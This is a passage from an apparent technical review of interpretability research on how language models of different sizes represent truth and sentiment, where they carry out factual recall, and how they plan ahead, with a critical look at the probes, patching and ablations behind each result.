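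One row does show a size effect with both probes. In the 13B model, the direction from "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together had an effect of only 0.26 on false statements, compared with 0.71 for "larger than" alone. The plots suggest that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison, which would make the differences in means largely cancel when pooled. In the 70B model, both kinds separate in the same direction, so the differences don't cancel, and the effects are 0.66 and 0.67. This is the best causal evidence that the two models represent these comparisons differently.

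The effect of 0.71 also shows that the 13B model already shares much of its representation of truth between topics, since a direction found from number comparisons changed its true-or-false answers about Spanish words.

The last two rows are a reason to be cautious about the word "truth". The difference-in-means direction for likely text had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, about as large as the effects of the truth directions. Truth and probability nearly coincide for Spanish translations, so this test cannot distinguish a direction for truth from one for plausibility.

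Where the models store information also complicates the comparison. Patching showed that the 7B and 13B models stored information about the whole statement at the closing full stop. The 70B model did so for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish translations, which were the statements used in the intervention test. That test did not include the 7B model, so the causal evidence on size compares only two models.

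### Negation and the choice of layer

Negation is a sharper test of a shared direction because it changes a statement's truth without changing the facts involved. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
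| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues concluded that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models, and their results support describing the trend by capability rather than size. Llama-3.1-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four topics instead of none, and it matched Llama-2-13B with fewer parameters. The two versions of Llama-3.1-70B are the same size but scored differently. Parameter count cannot explain these differences, so changes in training data or method must account for at least some of the trend.

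The threshold of 0.5 is also very low, and a topic that scores 0.51 counts the same as one that scores 1.0. Bao and colleagues did no interventions.

The study by Poulis and colleagues shows that results can also depend on which layer is probed. They probed all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4. On the negated statements, the same kind of probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers it transferred well.

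To explain this, Poulis and colleagues used a description that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024. It treats the part of an activation that depends on truth as

τ t(G) + τ p t(P)

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t(G) is a general truth direction. The vector t(P) is a polarity-dependent direction, along which the order of true and false reverses when the statement contains "not".

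A short calculation shows when a difference-in-means probe will fail. If we train it on affirmative statements, it points along t(G) + t(P). For negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along t(G) − t(P). The product of the two decides whether the probe ranks the negated statements correctly:

(t(G) + t(P)) · (t(G) − t(P)) = |t(G)|² − |t(P)|²

The probe works if the general direction is longer than the polarity-dependent direction, performs at chance if they are the same length, and gives reversed answers if the general direction is shorter.

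The measurements fit this well, although Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12 and reported that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional space was a passing stage in the model's processing.

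Bao and colleagues also read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, or layer 13 for the tuned version. For each model, they chose the layer that most widely separated true from false statements relative to the spread within each class. The layers they chose for the other models are roughly 33% to 41% of the way through the network, a range in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is still changing from one direction to the other. Near such a crossover, reading a model two or three layers later could change its result from failure to success on several topics. Researchers who compare model sizes using one layer from each model can therefore mistake a difference in depth for a difference in representation.

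A single direction does not separate true from false for every kind of statement, even in the later layers. In the same 8B model, a probe trained on statements about cities failed on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on statements of this counting type reached only about 0.82. Performance dropped as soon as the list had three cities, when the model could no longer succeed by checking two facts. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared much later in the network than those for facts.

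Asking the model "Is the following correct?" also changed the truth direction, making it nearly perpendicular to the original for simple facts. Poulis and colleagues repeated the tests on three more models, ranging from about 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. Transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed low in all of them, so the larger models in this range did not have a more general truth direction.

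### How a truth direction could form

It is not obvious why predicting text would require a language model to have a direction for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that detects one can better predict the text that follows. In a collection of annotated news articles, they found that two randomly chosen events from the same article were both reported as definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

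They built a small artificial version of this situation. Each training example names a subject and an attribute, then a second subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If the model can tell from the first pair which case it is in, its average loss on the second attribute falls by up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits. This is a full bit when half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

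In the one-layer transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the truth direction arises in three steps:

1. The subject retrieves the attribute that the model has memorised for it, and the stated attribute contributes the same pattern with the opposite sign.
2. If the statement is true, the two contributions partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. If it is false, they do not.
3. Layer normalisation, an operation that rescales each activation to a standard length, then enlarges whatever remains of a short vector. Components that were the same for every statement, such as the one that marks position, become larger for true statements. A linear probe can read the difference.

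In a version with 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Small transformers with two, five and nine layers, trained on real facts, also memorised the facts before developing the direction.

These results show that a truth direction does not require a large model, since one layer is enough when the training data make the direction useful. If the direction forms only after a model has memorised the relevant facts, a small model that has memorised fewer facts could lack it because its training has not reached that stage.

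Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same order of events in Pythia-6.9B. They tracked the share of facts the model could complete and how well a probe detected whether the preceding statements were true. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000 of training, the share of facts rose from 24% to 66% and the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.75. At the end of training (step 143,000), they were 88% and 0.83. The two rose together instead of in separate phases, and layer normalisation did not appear to create the direction. The artificial model therefore shows one way a truth direction can form, but probably not how it forms in Pythia.

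The experiments show that further training can make truth easier to read in a model of fixed size. A comparison of sizes would have to rule out training as the cause of any difference, for instance by matching the models on how many of the facts they know.

### One direction or several?

In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) seem to have found that larger models need more directions to represent truth, whereas we might expect them to need fewer if they represented it more simply. They looked for a cone, the set of all directions obtained by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular vectors. Removing any direction in a truth cone from a model's activations should make the model reject true statements.

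They used gradient descent to train cones with one to five dimensions. The training rewarded vectors that, when added, made the model answer "Yes" to false statements and, when removed, made it answer "No" to true ones. It also penalised changes to the model's output on unrelated instructions. They then sampled 64 directions from each cone. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers that became wrong.

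| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |

One direction was enough to switch nearly all the answers at every model size, but the models differ in how many other directions also work. Yu and colleagues concluded that the larger models have truth cones with at least five dimensions.

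However, the averages are only a weak test of whether the representation is five-dimensional. A random mixture of five perpendicular vectors usually lies close to the middle of the cone, with an average cosine similarity to it of about 0.87. If the model had only one truth direction and it ran through the middle, removing a typical sampled direction would remove about three quarters of it (0.87² ≈ 0.75). Testing each of the five vectors alone would distinguish a five-dimensional representation from a single direction.

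The vectors may also represent something other than truth. A direction for "about to answer yes" would satisfy both parts of the training objective, since adding it favours "Yes" and removing it favours "No". The vectors worked best at a relative depth of 0.60 to 0.75 and at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. The results therefore do not yet show that larger models represent truth itself in a more complex way, though they do count against the idea that larger models always have a single, simple direction.

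### Sentiment

Even small models handle sentiment well. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a single direction in models' activations with positive words at one end and negative words at the other. They used invented film reviews such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", filling both gaps with positive words or both with negative ones.

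Five ways of finding the sentiment direction gave similar answers in GPT-2 small, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. One was a clustering method that used only 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, without labels. In Pythia-1.4B, a direction found by the same method picked out positive and negative words in the opening of a Harry Potter novel in French. The sentiment direction also responded to context. In GPT-2 small, the value for "fail" in "You never fail" was negative in the first layers and positive by layer 10.

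Tigges and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1.4B uses the direction by patching only the part of an activation that lies along it, replacing it with the value from a review of the opposite sentiment. With the difference-in-means direction, this reversed the model's preference in 82% of the invented reviews and 17% of real ones from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. With a direction optimised for the largest causal effect, it reversed the preference in 100% of the invented reviews and 54% of the real ones. Random directions produced almost no reversals. The sentiment direction therefore affects the output, but on natural text the size of the effect again depends on how researchers find the direction.

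They also found that models collect sentiment at words and punctuation marks that have none of their own, which they call summarisation. They tested Pythia-2.8B on short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them. The model had to predict how one of them would feel at a gala. Patching the phrases about parties but not the commas after them reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%. Patching only the commas reduced it by 37%. In a version with full stops, the full stops' influence grew with distance, from 0.29 times that of the phrases with no extra text to 1.15 times after 22 irrelevant tokens.

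The same happened with real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues chose reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so the model's accuracy started at 100%. Accuracy fell to 62% when they removed the sentiment direction at every token. When they removed it only at the commas, accuracy fell nearly half as much, to 82%.

Tigges and colleagues describe summarisation as a feature of larger models with longer contexts, but their experiments do not show that it increases with size. They used GPT-2 small for the invented reviews, Pythia-1.4B for classification, and Pythia-2.8B for the stories, because it was the smallest model that could handle them. Any difference in summarisation could therefore come from the task rather than the model's size. Even GPT-2 small, the smallest of the three, stored sentiment at a neutral word, the second "movie" in the prompt. The results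 on truth do not support a steady increase either, since the largest Llama 2 model relied on the full stop in fewer cases than the two smaller ones.

The study found a sentiment direction in each model family but did not compare how well one direction captures sentiment at different sizes of the same family, so it does not show that sentiment becomes more linear with scale. The result is evidence that small and medium-sized models share a representation of sentiment.

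### Better representation or better knowledge?

A probe can only read what a model knows. Suppose a model has a perfect truth direction but knows the facts behind only a fraction k of the statements, and the probe guesses on the rest. The probe's accuracy is then

k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

which is 80% when k is 0.6 and 98% when k is 0.96. Learning more facts would raise the score just as a clearer representation would. Marks and Tegmark chose statements that their models were likely to understand, but they also note that larger models are better at telling true from false. The higher average transfer in larger models may therefore reflect knowledge as well as representation, and so may the poor separation in the 7B plots.

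When a model lacks the relevant information, a probe's accuracy moves towards 50%, so missing information cannot explain systematically reversed answers. A model has to encode which number is larger to separate "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in opposite directions. Llama 2 13B and 70B therefore differ in how they represent number comparisons at the layers examined, and the cancellation in the intervention results supports this. Llama-2-7B's failure on all six negated topics also suggests that the cause is not missing information, since guessing should have put some of them above 0.5.

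The two models may still perform the same steps at different layers. If the 13B model combines the order of the numbers with the word "larger" or "smaller" a few layers later than the 70B model does, only the location has changed. If the 13B model never forms a common direction and produces its answer some other way, the representation has changed for the network as a whole, and the algorithm probably has too.

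To decide between these, researchers would have to track both kinds of comparison through every layer of both models, using only the statements that both models label correctly. Tigges and colleagues similarly filtered film reviews for a single model.

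## Does factual recall move to other layers or components as models grow?

Models of very different sizes complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The answer is not in the prompt, so they have to retrieve it from their weights. The standard account of this retrieval comes from two GPT models. Later studies of other families and sizes have placed recall in other layers, and in attention heads as well as MLPs. A shift to other layers would change only where recall happens, but if larger models used different kinds of component, they might also be using a different algorithm.

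### How a model completes "The capital of France is"

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For this prompt it has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the starting vector of the subject, "France", so that the model loses track of which country the prompt is about.
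3. Repeat the noisy run with one stored activation put back, and measure how much the probability of "Paris" recovers.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They inferred that MLPs in this range of layers respond to the subject by adding its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

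Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from there. They blocked the last token of the prompt from attending to other tokens, a few layers at a time, in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking its view of the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its view of the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect came in earlier layers. The resulting account has three stages:

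1. Early MLPs enrich the last token of the subject with many of its attributes. For "France", these might include Paris, wine and the euro.
2. The last token of the prompt receives the relation, here "capital of".
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject.

Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of predictions. The heads that do it often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so even in the standard account attention does more than move a finished answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) divides some of these heads into subject, relation and mixed heads. Subject heads promote attributes of the subject, including ones irrelevant to the question. Relation heads respond to the relation and do not favour the correct answer over others. Mixed heads do both, and the model adds up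 all these contributions. In the example, the model could choose "Paris" because it is the only word promoted both as something French and as a capital.

*Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) found a similar layout in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers. Information about the subject and relation was at those words in the early to middle layers, and information about the answer was at the last token in the middle to late layers. The layout was similar whether the subject or the relation came first.

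### How precisely recall can be located

The apparent location of a fact within one model can change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The results tended to fall in the same region of the model, but a difference of a few layers between two model sizes could come from the wording alone.

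Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured the layer at which recall finishes. They copied the subject's activation after a given layer into all higher layers, which stopped the model from processing the subject any further. The earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer marks the end of recall at the subject. Over 2,000 facts per model, this was on average layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, or relative depths of about 0.14 and 0.22. The two models are the same size, so parameter count does not explain the difference.

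Hochman and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject. This main route had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vector as a step, and often skipped layers. For more than 80% of facts, they also found a deeper backup route that was enough by itself. The backup routes finished on average at layer 13.93 in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen when the researchers filled the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about another subject. When they used the route's own latest output instead, the backup routes finished at layers 17.73 and 20.87, while the main routes hardly changed.

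It is unclear whether the models use the backups when nobody intervenes. But because the backups exist, a fact may not have a single location even within one model. If an ablation forces one model, but not the other, to use its backup, the results could be mistaken for a large difference in where the two models store the fact.

### Early attention in Qwen

Meng et al. and Geva et al. had studied only GPT-type models. Choe, Cho et al. (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied the same methods to 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts per model. Causal tracing showed the expected peak in early MLPs for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. It showed a high peak in early attention for Qwen2.5-1.5B and for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained further to imitate its R1 model.

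A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the correct activation as before, but held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their noisy values in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovery this removed.

| Model | Loss with attention held | Loss with MLPs held |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
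| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on MLPs, as Llama does. Choe and colleagues think the test underestimates attention, because information can reach its destination through other heads and layers. So they ran a third test, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and measuring what share of the model's top 50 tokens resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, that share fell sharply without early MLPs. In the two Qwen models, it also fell sharply without early attention.

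Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention. Their tests show only that recall needs early attention, which could instead be preparing the input that the MLPs use to look up the fact. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) used causal tracing on GPT-J and also found a strong effect of attention in the earliest layers. It attributed this effect to the model assembling a subject's name from several tokens, and further tests suggested that attention was not an important part of recalling the fact.

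Choe and colleagues checked this explanation for Qwen by repeating the tracing with 100 sentences that had single-token subjects. Early attention still had a stronger effect in the Qwen models than in the GPT family, so assembling names cannot be the whole reason. But causal tracing in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) locates recall mainly in early MLPs in all four models it covers, including Qwen. Early attention is secondary in Qwen and in Dream, a model initialized from Qwen's weights. It is safest to say that Qwen relies on early attention more than GPT-2 XL does but still needs its early MLPs.

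#### The same families at several sizes

Choe and colleagues' additional results cover several sizes from each model family and show no trend with scale. Early attention contributed significantly in GPT-2 Large but not in the two smaller GPT-2 models or GPT-2 XL. In the Llama family, the 1-billion and 8-billion-parameter models lost the most without early MLPs, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost the most without early attention. Early attention and early MLPs both contributed in the Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

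In causal tracing, neither GPT-2 Small (12 layers) nor GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) had a clear peak in early attention. This also counts against a proposal that Choe and colleagues attribute to Meng and colleagues, that models with few layers may store facts there.

Choe and colleagues compared the models' designs and found no single feature that explains the split. Qwen2.5-1.5B has wider MLPs than GPT-2 XL, but Llama 3.1 8B has the widest of all and still shows the MLP pattern. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920, and both show the attention pattern, but GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B have numbers in between and show the MLP pattern. Vocabulary size does not explain the split either, because Llama's is close to Qwen's. The models that DeepSeek trained further mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from, so the cause probably lies in the original design or pretraining.

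### Grouped-query attention

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, a May 2026 preprint, Sohan Venkatesh argues that how widely a circuit is spread depends more on a model's type of attention than on its number of parameters.

Besides the queries and keys that decide where it attends, an attention head computes a value for each token, which is what it copies from that position. In standard multi-head attention, every head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. With h query heads and k key-value heads, both numbered from zero, the output of query head i is

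softmax(Q(i) K(g)ᵀ / √d) V(g), where g = ⌊i / r⌋ and r = h / k

Here d is the size of the head's vectors, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The purpose of sharing keys and values is to save memory. A model has to keep them for all previous tokens while it writes, and sharing them reduces this storage by a factor of r.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so query heads 0 to 5 share one key-value head and 6 to 11 share the other. Disabling one key-value head therefore disrupts half of the layer's attention. Venkatesh proposes that this sharing forces computation through a few bottlenecks, while standard attention lets computation spread over many heads.

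The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It covers indirect object identification (IOI, choosing the right one of two names), copying from repeated random sequences with induction heads, and factual recall. For each task, Venkatesh disabled heads one after another until performance fell by 80%. The factual results in the table use only facts that all three models in a family know.

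| Model | IOI | Repeated sequences | Factual recall | Factual accuracy lost without layer-0 attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 heads | Fails the task | 135 heads | Not reported |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 | 30% at most |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 | 30% at most |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 92.8% |

The Qwen models need fewer ablations on every task and at every size. Venkatesh also reports a "phase transition" in the Qwen family between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The most important attention head for facts is in layer 4 of the smallest model, but in layer 0, the first layer, of the two larger ones. If this result holds up, it is an example of factual recall moving to an earlier layer as models grow.

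#### Problems with the counts

For the smallest Qwen model, the paper's table and one passage of its text give one ablation for factual recall, but another passage gives eight. If eight is correct, recall becomes more concentrated as the model grows from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, but if one is correct, recall is equally concentrated in all three models and only the layer changes. The paper also describes the table's last column inconsistently, in one place as removing a single key-value head and in another as removing all the attention heads in layer 0.

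The counts are also not comparable between families, because one ablation in Qwen can silence the six or seven query heads that share a key-value head, while one in Pythia silences a single head. On the repeated sequences, six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B could disrupt up to 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. For factual recall, a large difference would remain even after counting query heads, with about six in Qwen against 50 in Pythia.

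In Pythia, recall becomes more concentrated with size when measured by the share of heads that must be removed before a model loses its facts. That share is 94% of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M, 13% in Pythia-1.4B and 9% in Pythia-6.9B. The number of heads falls from about 135 to 50 and then rises to 93.

The answer also depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, the number of ablations needed fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. But the smallest model knew 91 of the 493 facts and the largest knew 357, so the larger models were tested on harder facts. On the 84 facts that all three knew, Pythia-6.9B needed 93 ablations instead of 4. Any comparison of recall across sizes has this problem. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references and found that recall quality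 rises with model size and with how common the topic is in the training data, so the facts that only larger models know will tend to be rarer.

#### Does layer 0 recall facts?

Removing layer-0 attention might destroy factual accuracy by disrupting everything the model does, not just factual recall, because every later layer builds on the first layer's output. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites earlier work which found that models tolerate losing a middle layer fairly well but are sensitive to losing the first ones.

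The IOI results support this explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the top head for facts is head 6 of layer 0, and the top five for IOI are heads 6 to 10 of the same layer. By the formula above, these heads all share one key-value head. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top head for facts is head 0 of layer 0 and the top five for IOI are heads 1 to 5 of that layer. All six share one key-value head. Naming the capital of France and working out who received a drink have little in common except that the model must process a sentence first. A component essential for both is more likely to help process the sentence than to store facts.

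In Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in a middle layer did not harm IOI. For factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, ablations in layers other than layer 0 raised accuracy. These controls show that an arbitrary ablation does not break the model, but they don't show that the damage from layer 0 is specific to the task. A better test would disable the same key-value head and measure how well the model predicts ordinary text. If prediction also collapses, the bottleneck is not specific to recall.

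Even if the bottleneck is real, grouped-query attention may not be the cause. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method, and only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention would isolate its effect. The prompts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen answering questions. Grouping cannot explain the change within Qwen either. The 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion models both have two key-value heads per layer, with seven and six query heads per key-value head respectively, yet only the larger model has the layer-0 bottleneck. Llama also uses grouped-query attention, but most of the Llama models that Choe and colleagues tested relied mainly on early MLPs.

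The experiments also leave out the MLPs, the main site of recall in the standard account, so they cannot show whether recall moved from MLPs to attention or from one MLP layer to another.

### When "later" can mean "earlier"

Comparing layer numbers across models of different depths can be misleading, even when the measurements are sound. The most important IOI head in the three Pythia models is in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32. Its layer number rises as the models grow, but its relative position moves earlier, from two thirds of the way through the network to the middle.

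| Model | Layers | Top head's layer | Relative depth | Average layer of top five heads | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 12 | 0.50 | 12 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 23 | 0.72 |

The last two columns average the layers of the five top heads that Venkatesh lists for each model. By this measure, the mechanism moves to relatively deeper layers as models grow, the opposite of what the single top head suggests. The five heads are also widely scattered. In Pythia-1.4B they range from the first layer (0) to the last (23), so neither the top head nor the average describes the whole circuit well. Since each size has only one training run, some of these shifts may also be due to chance, as Trott's comparison of random seeds suggests.

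In tests of factual recall, changing the questions moved the top attention head about as far as model size supposedly did. In Pythia-1.4B, the top head was in layer 12 for all the facts the model knew and in layer 23 for the shared facts. In Pythia-6.9B, it was in layers 4 and 16, respectively.

### Do deeper models spread the same computation over more layers?

The direct evidence that recall moves with size is weak. Choe and colleagues tested several sizes, and their results show no trend. The evidence for a shift in Qwen comes from three models and an ablation that may damage processing in general. There is better evidence on the broader question of whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or to do the same computation in smaller steps.

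Csordás and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's. They measured the error as

‖h − f(s)‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the activation in the larger model, s the one in the smaller model, and f the map. If the larger model did something new in its extra layers, we would expect activations there that no layer of the smaller model predicts well. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is more like a stretched-out version of the smaller one. If that applies to recall, a fact that is ready at layer 7 of the smaller model should be ready at about layer 12 of the larger one.

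The maps show that the two models hold related information in a similar order. They don't show that the models compute it in the same way, because a linear map can succeed whenever two activations contain the same information, even if the models computed it differently. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one family.

Other experiments by Csordás and colleagues fit the idea that recall finishes fairly early. When Llama 3.1 70B was given mathematics problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network for earlier tokens had very little effect on the processing of later ones. If the same is true of factual prompts, the subject's attributes must be in place by about the middle of the network for the last token to use them. The team also found no sign that questions chaining more facts together used deeper layers.

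Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to four sizes of Qwen2.5. They made two estimates of the layer at which a model stops building new features and begins refining its prediction. The first is the layer where the model switches from mostly cancelling what is in the residual stream to mostly reinforcing it. The second uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into a prediction as if it came from the last layer, and takes the first layer where this prediction's distance from the final one has dropped below half its maximum. The table gives both estimates for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, with relative depth in brackets.

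| Model | Layers | Switch from cancelling to reinforcing | Early prediction close to final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 16 (0.61) | 21 (0.79) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 17 (0.64) | 25 (0.93) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 27 (0.58) | 40 (0.85) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 43 (0.69) | 60 (0.95) |

The first estimate puts the switch at roughly the same relative depth in all four models, as we would expect if larger models were stretched versions of smaller ones. By the second, larger models' predictions tend to settle later. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as simple and somewhat unstable. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit-lens estimate was layer 20 on HellaSwag but layer 1 on school mathematics.

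A probe that detects whether statements are true gives a similar result over a wider range of model sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the best layer for the probe rises from 16 of 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 64 of 80 in Qwen2.5-72B. Its relative depth stays between 0.64 and 0.80 in all seven sizes and is highest in the largest model. A probe can detect whether a statement is true only after the model has used the relevant facts, so these results don't show where recall happens.

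The probe works best at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and layer 19 in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models have 28 layers, and the larger one gets its extra parameters from width. More than quadrupling the parameter count therefore moved the best layer by one, which suggests that much of the apparent shift with size in other comparisons is an effect of depth. The same pair would be useful for studying recall, because layer number and relative depth give the same answer. Hochman and colleagues' measure of where recall finishes could be applied to both models, using facts that both models recall correctly, to test whether parameter count moves recall when depth is fixed.

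## Do larger models plan or compute answers where smaller ones rely on common patterns?

The right next word sometimes depends on a word that the model has not yet written. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", "an" is right only because "accountant" follows. A model could work out the noun first and choose the article to fit it, or it could always write "a", which is much more common in English. Both methods give the same article when the noun begins with a consonant sound, so models of different sizes could choose the same article before those nouns while using different mechanisms.

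### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this in the Qwen3 family. They use the term latent planning for planning that a model does without writing the plan out, and they require two things:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word later, beyond the next token.
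- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would be forward planning only, because the model does not need Austin to choose the word "is", which it would write whichever city was the capital.

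Predicting a future word with a probe does not meet either condition. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its later tokens are easy to predict, although the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an earlier experiment in which a probe predicted which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. In Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal.

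### How to build a feature circuit

The neurons in an MLP often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Hanna and Ameisen therefore used transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a much larger set of units called features. If h is the input and m the MLP's output,

z = f(W₁h + b₁) and m ≈ W₂z + b₂

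where z lists the features' activations, f is a simple nonlinear function, and training sets the weights W and b. Training also penalises large activations, so most features are zero on any given input and each tends to respond to one concept. The Qwen3 transcoders have 163,840 features per MLP. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers.

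They then build a circuit for one prompt in four steps:

1. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, and add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that the output stays the same.
2. Fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors of layer normalisation at their values for this prompt. Each feature's input is now a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations.
3. Work backwards from the output and calculate how much each feature directly adds to each later feature and to the scores of the output tokens.
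4. Keep the most influential features and connections, and group similar features by hand.

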